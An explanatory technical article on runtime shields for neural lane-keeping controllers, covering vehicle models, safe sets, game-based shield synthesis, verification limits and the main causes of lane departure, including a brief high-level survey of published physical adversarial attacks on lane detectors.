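# Runtime shields for neural network lane-keeping controllers

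## What does a shield add to a neural lane-keeping controller?

Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use a lane-keeping controller, software that steers the car to keep it within its lane and chooses a new steering command many times a second. In many recent designs, the controller contains a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters that a training algorithm has set from examples. Such a network can steer well for a long time and then output a command that takes the car out of its lane. Engineers cannot predict when this will happen by reading the parameters.

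A runtime shield is a separate, much simpler component that sits between the controller and the wheels. It checks each steering command just before the command takes effect, passes safe commands unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. Adding a shield doesn't change the network, but it makes the car's safety depend on a small program that engineers can analyse rather than on the network being right every time.

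### Two kinds of controller

Three quantities describe the task. The lateral offset, y, is the car's sideways distance from the centre of the lane. The heading error, ψ, is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's direction. The steering angle, δ, is the angle of the front wheels relative to the car's body. All three are positive to the left.

An end-to-end controller is a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a typical one, a Dave-2 network for a small-scale test car. It learned by imitation from 50 recorded laps, which came to nearly 180,000 samples after the researchers added mirrored copies. Some laps showed the car recovering after leaving the track. Such a network does not have to represent an offset or a heading error internally.

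In a modular controller, a perception network estimates where the car or the road is, and a separate control law steers. In the small self-driving platform of *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a network takes the camera image and outputs the two coordinates of a target point on the road ahead. A one-line rule converts the horizontal coordinate into a steering angle. Other control laws use the car's offset and heading error directly, steering right in proportion to how far left the car is and how far left it points. The control law can also be a neural network, and *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) places such designs between fully end-to-end and classical modular ones.

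*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out that faults are easier to trace in a modular system. The more important difference for shielding is that a modular controller often computes the car's position, which a shield needs. An end-to-end network outputs only a steering command, so the shield has to get the position from another source, such as a second network or a satellite receiver.

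### From "in the lane" to "able to stay in the lane"

To judge a command, a shield has to predict what the command will do. Lane-keeping shields often use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and which ignores any sideways slip of the tyres. Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, write it for a constant speed V and a wheelbase l, the distance between the axles. On a straight lane, with y measured at the middle of the rear axle, it comes down to two equations:

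dy/dt = V sin ψ

dψ/dt = (V / l) tan δ

Steering changes the car's heading, which then makes the car drift sideways, so the steering angle does not appear in the first equation. At 10 m/s with a wheelbase of 2.8 m, a steering angle of 5° to the left turns the car by about 18° per second. If the wheels straighten after a tenth of a second, the car still points 1.8° to the left and keeps drifting left at 0.3 m/s until something steers it back.

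The safety property is that every corner of the car stays between the lines. Vörös and colleagues draw a rectangle around the car and write one condition for each corner. For the front left corner it is

y + (l + l_f) sin ψ + (w/2) cos ψ < y_max

where l_f is the length of car in front of the front axle, w is the car's width and y_max is half the width of the lane. Their test car is 1.8 m wide and their lane 3.5 m, so a car parallel to the lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If it points 4° to the left, the front corner sticks out and the room on that side shrinks to about 0.6 m.

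A car that meets these conditions is in its lane now but may not be able to stay there. Suppose the same car is half a metre left of centre, points 4° left and travels at 30 m/s. All four corners are inside the lines, but the car is drifting left at 2.1 m/s. It then steers right with a sideways acceleration of 4.9 m/s², half of gravity. As in braking, the distance needed to stop the drift is the square of the sideways speed divided by twice the acceleration, here 0.45 m. The car ends up 0.95 m from the centre, about 10 cm over the line. At 10 m/s, the car drifts only 5 cm further during the same manoeuvre and stays in its lane.

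A shield therefore works with a safe set S, the offsets and headings x = (y, ψ) within which it has to keep the car. Every state in S must satisfy the corner conditions, and S must be forward invariant, meaning that if x(0) is in S, then x(t) stays in S for all t ≥ 0 under the shielded commands. The kinematic car in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) illustrates the shape to expect, with a safe set that reaches the sideways limit only for headings that do not point away from the centre line. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing has yet gone wrong that a detector could pick up.

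### What a shield does, and what it is not

At each time step, a shield uses an estimate of the car's state and a model of how the car moves to check whether the nominal command (the steering command that the controller proposes) would keep the car in the safe set. If it would, the shield outputs that command; otherwise, it outputs a different command that would keep the car in the set. A shield that makes the smallest change needed to a continuous command, such as a steering angle, is called a safety filter.

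A good shield keeps the car safe and is permissive, meaning it blocks few commands that would have been safe. A component that ignored the network and always steered for the centre of the lane would also be safe, but it would make the network pointless.

This scheme does not depend on the source of the nominal command. Vörös and colleagues tested their safety filter on a closed track with a human driver, who deliberately tried to steer out of a virtual lane at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. The filter overrode the steering only when the car came near the edge of the safe set, and gave control back once the car was safe again. The car stayed between the virtual lines at all three speeds. This is good evidence for the filter at low speed and with an accurate position, but little evidence of how often a neural network would trigger it. *Safety of Self-driving Cars* (2020), a Virginia Tech thesis, comes closer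 to the neural case, with trials of a shield on an end-to-end lane-keeping network in a simulator and on a 1/16-scale truck.

Several other safety measures resemble shields. A monitor watches the system and reports when a condition fails. If it only raises an alarm, the unsafe command still reaches the wheels, and someone or something else has to react in time. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, distinguish monitoring from two ways of intervening. Switching hands the whole system to a verified safe controller, whereas shielding rejects or modifies individual actions and leaves the advanced controller in charge. They note that a design can combine the two, using a shield for local violations and switching when the assumptions behind normal operation fail. The distinction between them is less clear in practice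 because some shields take their replacement command from a backup controller, a simpler and trusted steering law, for as long as the advanced controller's command is unacceptable.

A shield catches a lane-keeping network's mistakes without changing the network, whereas retraining changes the network in the hope of making those mistakes less frequent. A shield is often the only workable option when retraining costs too much or the network is a supplier's closed product, according to Shi, He and colleagues (2024) in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*. Building and running a shield typically requires only the network's inputs and outputs.

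A limit on the steering angle is not a shield either, because it takes no account of where the car is. In *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control*, Tatari (2026) steers a simulated car by blending the commands of a learned policy, which gets about 92% of the weight, with those of a conventional model-based controller, and clips the result to 0.4 radians (about 23°). The clipping keeps every command within the limit, but Tatari plainly states that it does not guarantee that the car stays near its path. If the learned policy commands full left while the conventional controller commands full right, the blend still steers left by about 0.34 radians.

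### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a runtime shield is older than neural steering and comes from the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple verified one and adds a module that switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that Simplex was first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system was running.

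*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but a slow one has been verified. Checking that a list is in order is easy, so the system can run the fast program, check the result and fall back on the slow program if the result is wrong or late. Control is harder because there may be no way to check whether a command is correct, but it is enough to know that the simple controller can still handle the state that follows. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the 747's control laws, can stabilise.

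The term "shield" in this sense comes from work on digital hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to automatically generate a component that enforces a few critical rules on a circuit too complex to verify. One example rule is that a traffic light controller must never show green to both roads. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and changes an output only when that output would break a rule. Only the shield, or the procedure that generates it, then needs certifying. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program or hold back its actions until they proved safe. Bloem and colleagues ruled out both because a circuit, like the controller of a moving car, has to produce an output at every step.

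Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, by solving a kind of game against the environment. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe action after the learner picks it. A shield on an already trained steering network usually corrects actions. The safety rule is guaranteed to hold whatever the learner does, provided that the model covers everything the real environment can do.

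### Four assumptions

That proviso is now central to how researchers in the field describe their results. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, stress that a shield's proof is about a model. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield does not protect against it. A shield also cannot make a vision system recognise what is in front of the car. For lane keeping, the guarantee depends on four assumptions.

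**The vehicle model is accurate enough.** The bicycle model ignores tyre slip, which grows with cornering force. *Rule-Based Safety-Critical Control Design using Control Barrier Functions* (2021) cites a recommended lateral acceleration limit of half the tyre friction coefficient times gravity, or about 4.9 m/s² when the coefficient is 1. The limit is lower on a wet or icy road. In the track tests of Vörös and colleagues, the car slipped slightly outside its safe set at some points and stayed in the lane only because the set was smaller than it had to be. The model also includes the road. In a simulation at 30 m/s in *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021), a supervised car left its lane at the second time step when the safe set did not account for information about the road ahead, but stayed in its lane with five steps of preview.

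A shield depends on an accurate estimate of the car's state. Vörös and colleagues used a high-precision satellite and inertial system that reported the state 200 times a second. A car that finds its lane by camera does not have an estimate this good. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that this is the weak point of the Simplex approach in self-driving cars, because it backs up the controller but not the perception, which is more complicated and error-prone. In a modular design, if the shield takes its offset from the same network as the control law, a wrong estimate affects both.

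A shield can fail if it assumes that steering commands take effect immediately. In *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Vörös and colleagues (2026) simulated a car at 10 m/s with a safety filter designed for instant steering. The filter kept the car in the safe set when there was no lag, but not when the steering responded with a lag of 0.3 seconds.

**Some filters assume the car can steer as sharply as the correction requires.** The basic filter of Vörös and colleagues can in principle command any wheel angle up to 90°. Chen and colleagues make the same simplification and acknowledge that such angles are unrealistic for most passenger cars, although the commands from their lag-aware filter stayed within a realistic range. At speed, tyre grip limits the usable steering angle much more tightly than the steering mechanism does. In the bicycle model, a car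 with a 2.8 m wheelbase travelling at 30 m/s reaches 4.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration at a steering angle of less than one degree.

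## How does a neural controller steer out of its lane, and why not rule this out beforehand?

A lane-keeping network can steer out of its lane because the camera image is poor, the road is unlike those in its training data, its small errors build up, or someone has altered the road to mislead it. Ideally, engineers would prove that none of these failures can happen before selling the car. Researchers have produced such proofs for some camera-based controllers, but only with small images, small networks and simplified surroundings.

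### Weather, glare and worn markings

A modular controller steers by an estimate of where the car is between the lines, so an error in that estimate can move the car off centre even if the control law is perfect. If the perception network places the lane centre half a metre too far left, the control law holds the car there. The car from the previous section would then have 0.35 m to spare on its left instead of 0.85 m. An end-to-end controller makes no explicit estimate, but it depends on the same pixels.

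Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, looked for such failures in driving logs from ordinary cars. The logs come from a collection that covers 389.1 hours and 62 car models, according to *OpenLKA* (2025). On fairly straight roads with good visibility and clear lines, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre. The failures clustered around faded markings, low contrast between the lines and the road surface, and sharp curves. On a pale road with white lines, one car drifted 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left as a truck was passing on that side. Rain spray and snow also hide the lines, and direct sun overexposes them. An early description of the same collection, also titled *OpenLKA* (2025), reports that one car ended up more than a metre to the right of the lane centre in a sudden downpour.

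Wang and colleagues took each car's position from the vision model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many production cars. The measured positions are therefore least reliable where the lane markings are hardest to detect. Drift can also have causes other than perception. A Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide in a sharp left-hand curve, probably because built-in limits on steering torque or steering rate stopped it from turning in quickly enough.

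To isolate the effect of weather, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HG-Lane*, used an image-generating model to produce snow, rain, fog, night and dusk versions of daytime road scenes without moving the lane lines. They trained CLRNet, a leading lane-detection network, on normal images only and scored it by F1, which penalises both missed and invented lines and reaches 100 for a perfect result. The network scored 83 on normal images, 70 in rain, 59 in fog and 46 in snow.

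Training on six times as many normal images barely changed the score in fog, and the score at night fell from 70 to 63. The network needed more varied images, and when the training set covered all six conditions, every score rose to 85 or more. The same generator made the training and test images, though, so the gain in real weather may be smaller.

### Roads unlike the training data

Training adjusts a network's outputs on the examples in its training data, but nothing guarantees a sensible steering command on a very different road. Some gaps in the available data are large. *SnowyLane* (2025) reports that the lane-detection datasets that include bad weather have only a few images of falling snow and none of snow-covered roads.

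A network outputs a command at every time step, whether or not its training covered the road ahead. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested openpilot's lane-keeping model on junction turns, which its developers did not design it to handle. The model completed 19% of the turns in one photorealistic simulator and 11% and 3% in two others. Retraining 5% of its parameters raised these figures to 76%, 56% and 47%. Recorded human drives passed between 88% and 100% of the time.

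### Small errors that grow

Many driving networks learn by imitating recorded human driving, in which the car is nearly always close to the lane centre and pointing along the road. When the network steers, each command moves the car and so changes the next image. If one command is slightly too far left, the next image is taken from slightly left of the usual position, with the car pointing slightly left. Such images are rarer in the training data, so the next command is likely to be a little worse, and the car can move step by step into situations that no human driver recorded.

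A test on recorded drives cannot show whether a neural controller will steer out of its lane, because the next recorded image is the same whatever the network outputs. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), a study by openpilot's developer comma.ai, compared three versions of a driving network. One was trained on recordings alone. The other two were trained in simulators, where the network's own commands determined the next image and a second model supplied the action that would bring the car back. The version trained on recordings had the smallest error on recorded drives. Each version then drove in a separate simulator, starting slightly off its normal position, to test whether it would settle into a good place in the lane. The version trained on recordings passed 5 of 24 tests, and the other two each passed all 24.

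*Lao Siji* (2026), another study based on openpilot, found the same mismatch. Longer training on recordings gave the best accuracy on them but added the most at-fault failures when the model drove by itself. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a model trained by imitation steered back too little near the road edge and drifted off the road. After training on its own simulated driving, the same model slowed down and recovered.

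Errors do not always grow. In tests by Gao and colleagues, four models completed 87–91% of straight stretches in one simulator, because a car that drifts on a straight road usually steers back. Two others completed only 54% and 67%. Turns were much harder, and the car's heading mattered a great deal in them. Rotating the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of sideways shifts, because 5 cm is a small shift. A car pointing 4° off course drifts that far in only 0.7 m of travel.

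More training on recoveries did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues retrained their model on examples in which they had pushed the car off its line and labelled the way back. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, while a version trained for just as long without the new data recovered from 14. But without pushes, it completed no more turns on any of the three benchmarks, so the retraining had not fixed the deviations that the model produced itself.

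### Deliberate changes to the road

People can also cause lane-detection errors on purpose. In preliminary tests described in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues used road patches that resembled dirt to make a lane-keeping system cross its lane boundary in as little as 1.3 seconds. The full study, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which appeared at the peer-reviewed USENIX Security Symposium in 2021, tested a production lane-centring system on 80 scenarios from real driving recordings. In the simulated safety tests, the attack led to a collision every time, even with automatic emergency braking. In the real-vehicle test, the researchers injected a recorded attack instead of driving over a patch. *Too Good to Be Safe*, presented at the same conference, describes how small crafted changes also tricked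 lane detection.

Later work has widened the range of attacks. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes patterns of light and shadow that lane detectors wrongly identify as markings, so an attacker does not have to touch the road. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), an attacker plants altered images in the training data so that an ordinary object later triggers a wrong detection. The attack worked on 57% of images from closed roads, a lower rate than in simulation. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends physical attacks from lane detectors to networks that build a map of the road as the car drives.

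Fooling one network does not necessarily make a car crash. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection had no effect on a complete driving system, with its tracking, planning and control. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of existing safeguards in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They simulated openpilot with emergency braking, range checks on its commands and a simulated driver. They altered the network's outputs by amounts taken from earlier attack studies instead of rendering patches. Attacks on the steering remained hard to counter, although very alert drivers prevented more accidents. Emergency braking also showed some potential to prevent sideways accidents, in contrast to the collisions in *Dirty Road Can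 Attack*.

### How little time there is

Whatever the cause, a small steering error takes a car out of its lane quickly. Suppose a car is at the centre of a 3.5 m wide lane, so y_max is 1.75 m, and is pointing straight ahead at V = 20 m/s (72 km/h). It has a wheelbase l of 2.8 m, a front overhang l_f of 0.6 m and a width w of 1.8 m. The controller then holds a constant steering error δ of 1° (0.01745 radians) to the left.

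For small angles, the bicycle model gives a heading error that grows steadily and an offset that grows with the square of time:

ψ(t) = (V δ / l) t

y(t) = (V² δ / 2l) t²

The front left corner reaches the line when

y(t) + (l + l_f) ψ(t) + w/2 = y_max

With the numbers filled in, this becomes

1.25 t² + 0.42 t = 0.85

and the solution is t ≈ 0.67 s. By then the car has travelled about 13 m and points 4.8° to the left. The middle of its rear axle has moved 0.56 m sideways, and the remaining 0.29 m comes from the front corner swinging out. Halving the steering error to 0.5° extends the time only to about one second.

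At 20 images per second, the camera captures 13 images in 0.67 s, and computing a command and turning the wheels take up part of that time. A human driver is unlikely to step in soon enough. The openpilot simulations that included a driver used an average reaction time of 2.5 s, after which this car would be nearly 8 m to the left, more than two lanes away.

### Why not prove the network safe in advance?

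Verification means proving that a system has a stated property for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. For a camera-based controller, the first obstacle is stating the property. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), a study of a network from the carmaker Audi, gives the example that the network should never suggest steering strongly to the left when the road in the image bends strongly to the right. The steering part is a simple inequality, but no one can write "the road bends strongly to the right" as a condition on pixel values, let alone "all images of this road" in every light and weather. If a verification tool considers every combination of pixel values, it finds counterexamples that look nothing like a road, and experts reject them.

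The other obstacle is size. Even an 8×16 greyscale image, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Verification tools compute bounds on the output for a whole set of inputs at once instead of checking each input, but the bounds tend to loosen with every layer of the network and every time step of the drive. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that formal verification is out of reach for most realistic, state-of-the-art designs because their networks have up to billions of parameters. Developers also keep retraining their networks, and how to carry a proof over from one version to the next is still an open question.

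Researchers have nevertheless verified some complete systems, in which a camera, a network and a moving vehicle affect one another. To do this, they replaced "all images" with something a verification tool can handle.

Habeeb, D’Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a computer-graphics scene made of coloured triangles. For a small region of possible camera positions, their tool computes an interval image, which gives each pixel a range of colours wide enough to cover every view from that region. An existing verification tool then finds which directions (left, straight or right) the network could output for images within those ranges. The region is moved in those directions for one time step, and the process repeats. If a path hits an object, the tool traces the path back and splits the region into smaller pieces to check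 whether the collision can really happen or results only from the wide colour ranges.

The test systems were a road-following drone, with a 49×49-pixel camera and a six-layer network, and a warehouse robot, with a similar camera and a five-layer network. In a street scene with 95,850 edges, the tool took about 76 hours to prove that a 10.5 m flight was safe. A car at 20 m/s covers that distance in about half a second. For flights and drives of 25.5 m in five large scenes, the tool had produced no result after 20 hours. The method also assumes that nothing in the scene moves and that the camera always points in the same direction. The fixed direction is a serious restriction for lane keeping because heading error alters every image.

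Another approach is to train a generator network that takes the vehicle's state, such as its position and heading, and outputs the image the camera would record. Joining it to the controller forms a larger network whose input is a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. An early application was to a controller for keeping a taxiing aircraft on a runway at 5 m/s. The task resembles modular lane keeping, since the controller steers using a perception network's estimate of sideways position and heading error. However, the images had only 8×16 greyscale pixels.

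The newest results, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), are for emergency braking in a driving simulator with 32×32-pixel images. The researchers divided the starting distances, up to 60 m, and speeds, up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. For greyscale images, an earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new method decided all of them, finding that 6,536 were safe and 3,464 contained at least one start that led to failure. We can learn little about the network from most of those failures, because even with the strongest braking in the benchmark, about 7.9 m/s², no controller could stop in time from roughly 31% of the starting states.

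The greyscale proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. For colour images, the method decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and the researchers estimate that a complete result would take about 3,600 hours. They also found that more accurate perception networks can be harder to verify. In ten hours, their method verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network but only 10 with a larger attention-based one, which estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

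Researchers disagree about how a generator should represent changes in light and weather. Older generators had extra random inputs, so that one state could produce many images. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that these inputs are harmful because they have no physical meaning. The verification tool must allow a wide range for them, they say, and so considers images that no real camera would record. Their generator outputs exactly one image per state, which made the bounds on the safety margin between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. They used 96×96-pixel images, four-layer controllers and a two-second braking task. However, a proof for one image per state does not cover any variation in light or weather. Akinwande and colleagues raise this objection and instead give their generator inputs for physical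 conditions such as lighting.

*Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following* (Ma, 2024) applies a generator to lane keeping. It combines a lane-detection network with a steering controller trained by reinforcement learning, and verifies the system's safety properties in several simulated driving scenarios.

All of these proofs are about generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on simulated images and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. Work on perception contracts bounds the perception error instead of generating images.

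**Property characterisers.** The Audi study uses a small extra network, the property characteriser, trained to detect from neuron values near the main network's output whether the road bends to the right. A verification tool then checks whether any set of these values could make the characteriser report a right-hand bend while the main network suggests steering far left. The method does not model the camera, and it can handle a large network because only the last few layers need analysing. To exclude unrealistic values, the proof assumes that the neurons stay within limits recorded on training images, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway.

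Under these conditions, the researchers proved that when the road bends right, the network would never output far-left steering, but they could not prove that it would never output straight-ahead steering. For some other properties, such as whether there is traffic in the next lane, the characteriser did little better than chance, apparently because the last layers no longer contained that information. The characteriser can also be wrong about the road, in which case the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

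Even this proof needs a monitor that runs while the car is driving, checks that the neuron values stay within the recorded limits, and raises a warning if they do not. The proof for a shield involves a few quantities, such as offset, heading and steering angle, instead of thousands of pixels, and it remains valid when the network is retrained.

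## How is a shield computed from a lane-keeping rule?

A shield needs a safe set and, for each state in it, a list of the commands that keep the car in that set. If the car has finitely many possible states and commands, a computer can work out both exactly from the lane-keeping rule by solving a game. Real offsets and steering angles vary continuously, so engineers first have to reduce them to a finite number of cases, and most of the difficulty is in this step.

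### A game against the environment

The two players are the controller and the environment. At each step, the controller picks a steering command, and the environment then picks the next state from those the model allows, including those caused by the worst gust of wind or the most slippery patch. The environment wins if the car ever reaches an unsafe state, meaning one that breaks the rule; otherwise the controller wins, however long the drive lasts. Although real wind isn't adversarial, a strategy that beats the worst possible opponent also works in ordinary weather, and it doesn't require an estimate of how likely each gust is.

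The computer solves the game backwards from the unsafe states. Let S₀ be the set of all states that obey the rule. Each round removes the states in which every command gives the environment a way out of the current set:

Sₖ₊₁ = {x in Sₖ : for at least one command a, every possible next state is in Sₖ}

The computation stops when a round removes no states. The remaining states form the safe set S, which game theorists call the winning region. S is forward invariant because every state in it has a command that keeps the car in S, whatever the environment does.

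For each state x in S, the shield then stores all the commands with this property:

ρ(x) = {a : every possible next state is in S}

This is the maximally permissive strategy. Any command it leaves out would let the environment eventually force the car out of its lane, so no shield can block less and still guarantee the rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites the classical result that this strategy is unique and depends only on the current state. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of commands.

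### A lane with 25 states

A very small lane is enough to illustrate the whole procedure. The car's offset y and heading p each take whole-number values from −2 to 2, where p is the number of cells the car drifts sideways per step. The controller's command a is −1 (steer right), 0 or +1 (steer left). At each step, y becomes y + p and p becomes p + a, with p limited to the range −2 to 2. The car leaves its lane if y goes outside that range. As on a real road, a command changes the heading first and the offset one step later. For now, the environment introduces no variation, so the current state and the command determine the next state.

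The first round removes six of the 25 states: (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) and their mirror images on the right. In each of these states, the car is still in its lane, but its heading takes it out at the next step and no command can act in time to prevent this.

The second round removes (0, 2) and (0, −2). In (0, 2), the car is at the lane centre but points hard left. Its next offset is 2, and its next heading is 1 if it steers right and 2 otherwise. The first round has already removed both (2, 1) and (2, 2), so the car will eventually break the lane-keeping rule however it steers. The third round removes nothing, and 17 states remain.

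The table lists the safe commands in every state, with the left edge of the lane on the left.

| | y = 2 | y = 1 | y = 0 | y = −1 | y = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | lost, round 1 | lost, round 1 | lost, round 2 | −1 | −1 |
| p = 1 | lost, round 1 | −1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | any |
| p = 0 | −1, 0 | any | any | any | 0, +1 |
| p = −1 | any | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | +1 | lost, round 1 |
| p = −2 | +1 | +1 | lost, round 2 | lost, round 1 | lost, round 1 |

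In (1, 1), the car is left of centre and drifting further left, so it has to steer right at once. In (0, 1), it can either steer right or hold its heading for one more step. A checker that looked only one step ahead would also accept +1 in (0, 1), because the car would still be in its lane at (1, 2), but it would be outside the lane one step later.

The result changes a lot when the environment can also move the car. Suppose a crosswind from the right can push the car one cell to the left at any step, after the controller has chosen its command. The same procedure then leaves 12 safe states, and (0, 1) is no longer one of them. If the wind can push the car one cell in either direction, successive rounds remove 12, 6, 4 and 3 states, leaving no safe states.

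No shield can exist for this lane and this wind, because the wind can force the car out of the lane even if it starts at the centre, pointing straight ahead. The wind first pushes the car left to (1, 0), so it has to steer right. A push to the right in the same step returns it to the centre, now pointing right. The car steers left to straighten up, but a second push to the right puts it at the right edge and a third puts it outside the lane. Könighofer and colleagues note that the practical remedy in such cases is to lower the safety requirement, if the application permits it.

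### Choosing the replacement command

If the nominal command is not on the list for the current state, the shield replaces it. Several commands may be safe, and the game does not determine which one to use. Suppose the car is in (0, 1) and the network outputs +1. The closest safe command is 0, which leads to (1, 1), where the shield accepts only −1 and will probably have to replace the network's command again. Steering right instead leads to (1, 0), where the shield accepts any command.

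Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, suggest choosing by robustness, the smallest number of steps in which the car could reach an unsafe state. That number is 2 from (1, 1) and 3 from (1, 0), so this criterion picks −1. Both actions give the same guarantee, but the choice affects how sharply the car steers and how soon the shield has to correct it again.

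In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared several criteria for choosing the replacement action with a random choice among the safe actions. They used a simulated car that has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. Minimising interventions cut their number by 15% but raised the driving cost by about 4%. Minimising the driving cost cut it by 5% but raised the number of interventions by 29%. A controller trained with the shield switched on had a 39% lower driving cost. The replacement criterion therefore matters less than whether the network trained with the shield, but an engineer who gets a finished network from a supplier can change only the criterion.

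The list is empty for states outside the safe set. A car should never reach such a state, but a model error can put it there, so the shield needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a fixed action such as braking, or the least dangerous action available. When Cano Córdoba and colleagues shielded a simulated car against hitting pedestrians, rounding in the model occasionally led the game into states with no safe action, though the car never broke the safety rule in those tests.

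### From yes-or-no signals to real steering angles

The 25-state shield chooses among three commands, but a steering angle can be any number within a range. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the game finite by describing real-valued signals with predicates, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the steering angle is below 2°". The game uses only the truth values, so once the shield has chosen them, a separate step must then find a number that fits.

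Sometimes no such number exists. Wu and colleagues show this with an engine controller that regulates the air-fuel mixture. Its output μ is the mixture's relative error. |μ| must stay below 0.2 in power mode and settle below 0.02 after the engine returns to normal mode. The two predicates are B₁, |μ| < 0.2, and B₂, |μ| < 0.02.

Suppose the engine has just left power mode and μ is 0.3, so both predicates are false. The rule now requires B₂ to be true. Earlier Boolean shields changed as few truth values as possible, so such a shield would make B₂ true and leave B₁ false. No value of μ can satisfy this output, because μ would have to be both below 0.02 and at least 0.2.

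Wu and colleagues remove the contradictions before deployment, using two automata (small state machines that read the signals step by step). They reject having the shield detect a contradiction at runtime and try another combination, because the corrected output has to appear in the same clock cycle as the faulty one and there is no general limit on how many attempts the shield would need.

The feasibility automaton enters an "infeasible" state whenever no real number fits the truth values chosen for the shield's outputs. That state is unsafe in the game, so the winning strategy never chooses such values.

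The relaxation automaton covers what the shield receives. The controller being shielded cannot produce a μ that is below 0.02 and above 0.2 either, and a clock cannot run backwards. The game counts such inputs as harmless because they will never occur, which spares the shield from having to prepare for them. A state of the combined game is safe if it is

(safe in the Boolean game and feasible) or impossible

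Without the relaxation automaton, the environment could win with physically impossible moves, and the algorithm might wrongly report that no shield exists.

The tool finds the contradictions using linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities while minimizing some quantity. If a combination of predicates also depends on the shield's inputs, the tool must check that a suitable output exists for every input.

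When the car is driving, a command that satisfies the rule passes through with its exact value. If the shield has to change a truth value, it first predicts a new number from the signal's recent history and checks whether it fits. If it does not, the linear-programming solver finds one. Many numbers may fit, and jumping between them could be harmful in itself. With the limit of 0.2, for example, a solver might return −0.19 at one step and 0 at the next. The solver therefore minimises the distance from the average of the last N outputs:

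|vᵢ − (vᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ₋₂ + … + vᵢ₋ₙ) / N|, with n = N

Suppose the last three steering commands were 1.0°, 1.2° and 1.4° to the left, the rule limits the angle to 2°, and the network then outputs 6°. With N = 3, the corrected command is 1.2°, although the safe command closest to the network's would be 2°. The objective keeps the command close to recent ones rather than to the network's output, which works well if that output is a brief glitch but poorly if the road has started to bend.

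Wu and colleagues tested 13 shields for seven kinds of system on an ordinary desktop processor. Computing a shield took between 0.08 and 1.15 seconds. At run time, a shield took less than one microsecond when the output was already safe and less than half a millisecond when it had to find a replacement. A lane-keeping controller that outputs 20 commands per second has 50 milliseconds for each, so even the slower case takes less than 1% of that time.

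The driving benchmark concerns speed at a junction, not steering. One rule requires the car to hold a set speed while another vehicle is at least 4 m away, and the other requires it to stop for at least two seconds when the vehicle is closer. The shield for both rules has 164 states and took 0.8 seconds to compute. Prediction was meant to produce corrections faster than solving, but it took 318 microseconds compared with 202 for solving. It was also slower for three of the other shields.

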